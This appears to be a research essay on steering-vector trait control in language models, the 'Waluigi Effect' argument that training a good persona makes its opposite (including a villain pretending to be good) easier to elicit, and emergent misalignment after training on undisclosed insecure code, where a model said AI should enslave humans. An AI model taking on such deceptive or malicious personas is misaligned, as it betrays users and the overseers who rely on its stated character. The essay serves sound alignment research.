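A different way of making the vector should remove the common part. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, have a model answer questions under instructions to express a trait and again under instructions to suppress it. They average the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it writes, and take the difference between the two conditions. Whatever both conditions share, such as the ability to chat, largely cancels out. They then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, and a negative multiple subtracts it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another language model rated how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100:

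| Trait | −1 × vector | No change | +1 × vector | +2 × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

Subtraction lowers every score, but each score measures only the named trait. An answer that scores 54.8 for calm could be anxious or merely flat. Telling these apart would require subtracting the "calm" vector and then measuring nervousness. The scores therefore show that the trait weakened, but not whether its opposite appeared.

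Feng and colleagues have better evidence for a reversal. They used a questionnaire that puts outgoing and solitary at opposite ends of one scale. Adding the "outgoing" vector and subtracting the "solitary" one raised extraversion more than adding "outgoing" alone. Subtracting one trait therefore pushed the model towards its opposite, although the "outgoing" vector was already pushing it that way. Their vectors for opposing traits also point in strongly opposite directions, unlike the "high" and "low" vectors of Sun and colleagues.

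Opposite directions can still have unequal effects. Adding the "self-interested" vector at double strength raised that trait only to 20.8, while adding a "careless" vector at single strength raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. Feng and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training. But on a different model and test, the same method produced a score of 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, which is what they call the same end of the scale there. How far a trait can move depends on the trait, the model and the test.

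*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) gives a theorem on when subtracting a trait's vector should work. The theorem assumes that a trait's score changes almost in proportion to small shifts along the trait's vector. If the vectors of two traits are at right angles, subtracting enough of one suppresses that trait and preserves the other, though the guarantee for the preserved trait weakens as the amount subtracted grows. A trait counts as suppressed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays below 1 by at least some fixed amount. The theorem therefore rules out full expression of the subtracted trait but does not show that the opposite trait appears.

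*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two models but only added vectors, so its results don't show whether subtracting a vector removes a trait or produces its opposite. The models' default traits barely moved. All nine traits useful for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, were defaults in both models. The largest gains were in traits that the defaults exclude, including exaggeration, making things up and flattery. This doesn't show that bad traits are easier to produce than good ones, because a trait counts as a default only if it already scores at least 70 out of 100, so it can gain at most 30 points. A model that was rude by default might gain just as much from a "polite" vector.

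Their results also count against the claim that positive mixtures are easy. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once, both traits in some pairs scored more than 20 points lower than when each vector was added alone. When Sun and colleagues combined five vectors, the correlation between the intended and measured strength of a trait fell to about 0.58, from above 0.9 for single vectors. Subtraction causes its own problems, as the disclaimers show, but positive and negative weights differ less sharply than the conjecture suggests.

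### The Waluigi argument and the model's own probabilities

Vectors change a model from outside, but a trained model also assigns its own probabilities to the characters that could appear in a text, and these may favour a character's opposite. Cleo Nardo argued this in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), claiming that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier for the chatbot to show the opposite property. Nardo calls the intended character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, after two Nintendo video game characters.

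One of Nardo's reasons, mentioned earlier, is that traits are complex and their signs are simple, so

K(waluigi given luigi) is much smaller than K(waluigi).

For an exact negation, this follows from the conditional bound proved earlier. But a language model does not choose characters by the length of their shortest program. Nardo therefore suggests that a different quantity matters more inside the model:

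S(X) = −log₂ P(X),

where P(X) is the probability that the model itself gives to character X. Nardo calls S the semiotic complexity. P is a learned prior, which comes from the texts the model has read.

The proof of the constant bound for K does not apply to S. A short program can always reverse another program's output, but a learned prior need not give similar probabilities to a character and its opposite. For example, it could give the character a probability of 1 in 1,000 and its opposite a probability of 1 in 1 billion.

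How likely a character's opposite is once the character is present depends on how often the two appear together. Suppose one text in 4 million contains a certain villain, so specifying the villain takes about 22 bits. If one in eight texts about a hero also contains that villain, specifying the villain takes only 3 bits once the hero has appeared. If the two never appear in the same text, the hero's presence makes the villain less likely, even if the shortest program for the villain is the hero's program with a minus sign.

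Nardo's other reasons concern such patterns in text. Stories often pair a hero with a villain. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum with a banner against discussing some topic probably has members who discuss it. These observations support a low S without relying on program length. The argument about signs supports a low S only if the model has learned to treat the sign of a trait as separate and easy to change. Feng and colleagues found opposing vectors, which are some evidence that models do this for common personality traits.

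According to a later forum post, the argument about signs fails for simple, familiar traits. A program that recognises kindness from scratch would be very long, so K is high. But a trained model has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean, so both have a low S. If "unkind" takes 4 bits to specify, making the model kind first can save at most 4 bits, and probably saves none. The possible saving is much larger for an elaborate character whose opposite takes 40 bits. The objection does not apply to the reasons based on stories and rules, since kind and unkind people also appear together in text.

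The post also distinguishes the probability of an opposite character from how well the model plays it. More training in goodness might make a villain more likely without making it more villainous. Many children's stories, for example, have a very good hero and a barely wicked villain. Some properties also have several opposites or none, so there may be no single waluigi.

The argument about signs doesn't favour bad characters, since a villain's description is just as useful for finding the hero. Nardo instead derives an asymmetry from the fact that villains in stories pretend to be good more often than heroes pretend to be evil. Good behaviour therefore fits both a sincere character and a pretender, whereas a single cruel act can expose the pretender. The asymmetry would shrink if the model had also been trained on many stories about decent people who lapse and villains who reform. Before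 training, random weights can treat a function and its negation alike, so this kind of asymmetry has to come from what the model learns.

### How far narrow training spreads

If a learned prior groups good traits together and bad traits together, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour could make it worse in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Emergent Misalignment* when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

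The same kind of training did not make the model misaligned when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the model learned something about the character who writes the code. Under the model's learned prior, a generally malicious assistant may be a simpler explanation of the original examples than an assistant that is malicious only when writing code.

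The trained model was still far from pursuing −U. Around 80% of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, whereas an agent with exactly reversed values would have no reason to give a good answer except to deceive. Betley and colleagues found a range of bad behaviour, which can occur without the whole goal being reversed.

The evidence that training in good behaviour generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems or on documents about the principles Claude should follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, who leads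 interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These reports seem to suggest that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good, but they are not comparable enough to establish it. Training on flawed code affected answers about the future of humanity, while good behaviour in test-like cases did not carry over to the audits. However, the models, training examples and tests all differed, and Lindsey's remark is a general judgement about a company's training methods. Some good training also spread, since training a model to give advice to other people changed what the model did itself.

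The starting points differed too. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions before training, so its score on them could only stay the same or get worse. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on secure code, which is the closest thing to the reverse of their main experiment. That model did not become misaligned, but the questions could not have shown whether it became better aligned.

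A model's starting probabilities could produce an asymmetry even if training treated good and bad behaviour alike. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant writes flawed code half of the time, and a decent one does so 1% of the time. One flawed example raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. One secure example lowers it only from 1% to 0.5%. Real training does not follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation illustrates why examples of rare behaviour can change a model more than examples of behaviour it already treats as likely. If most assistants in the training text were malicious, a few good examples could have the larger effect.

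A fair comparison would start from a model that misbehaves about half the time. Researchers would train one copy on a narrow kind of good behaviour and another on the opposite behaviour, with the same number of examples, and then give both copies the same unrelated questions. If the copy trained on bad behaviour still changed more, the difference would be hard to attribute to one copy having more room to change or to one behaviour being rarer at the start. It would be evidence that the training process or the learned prior favours one sign.
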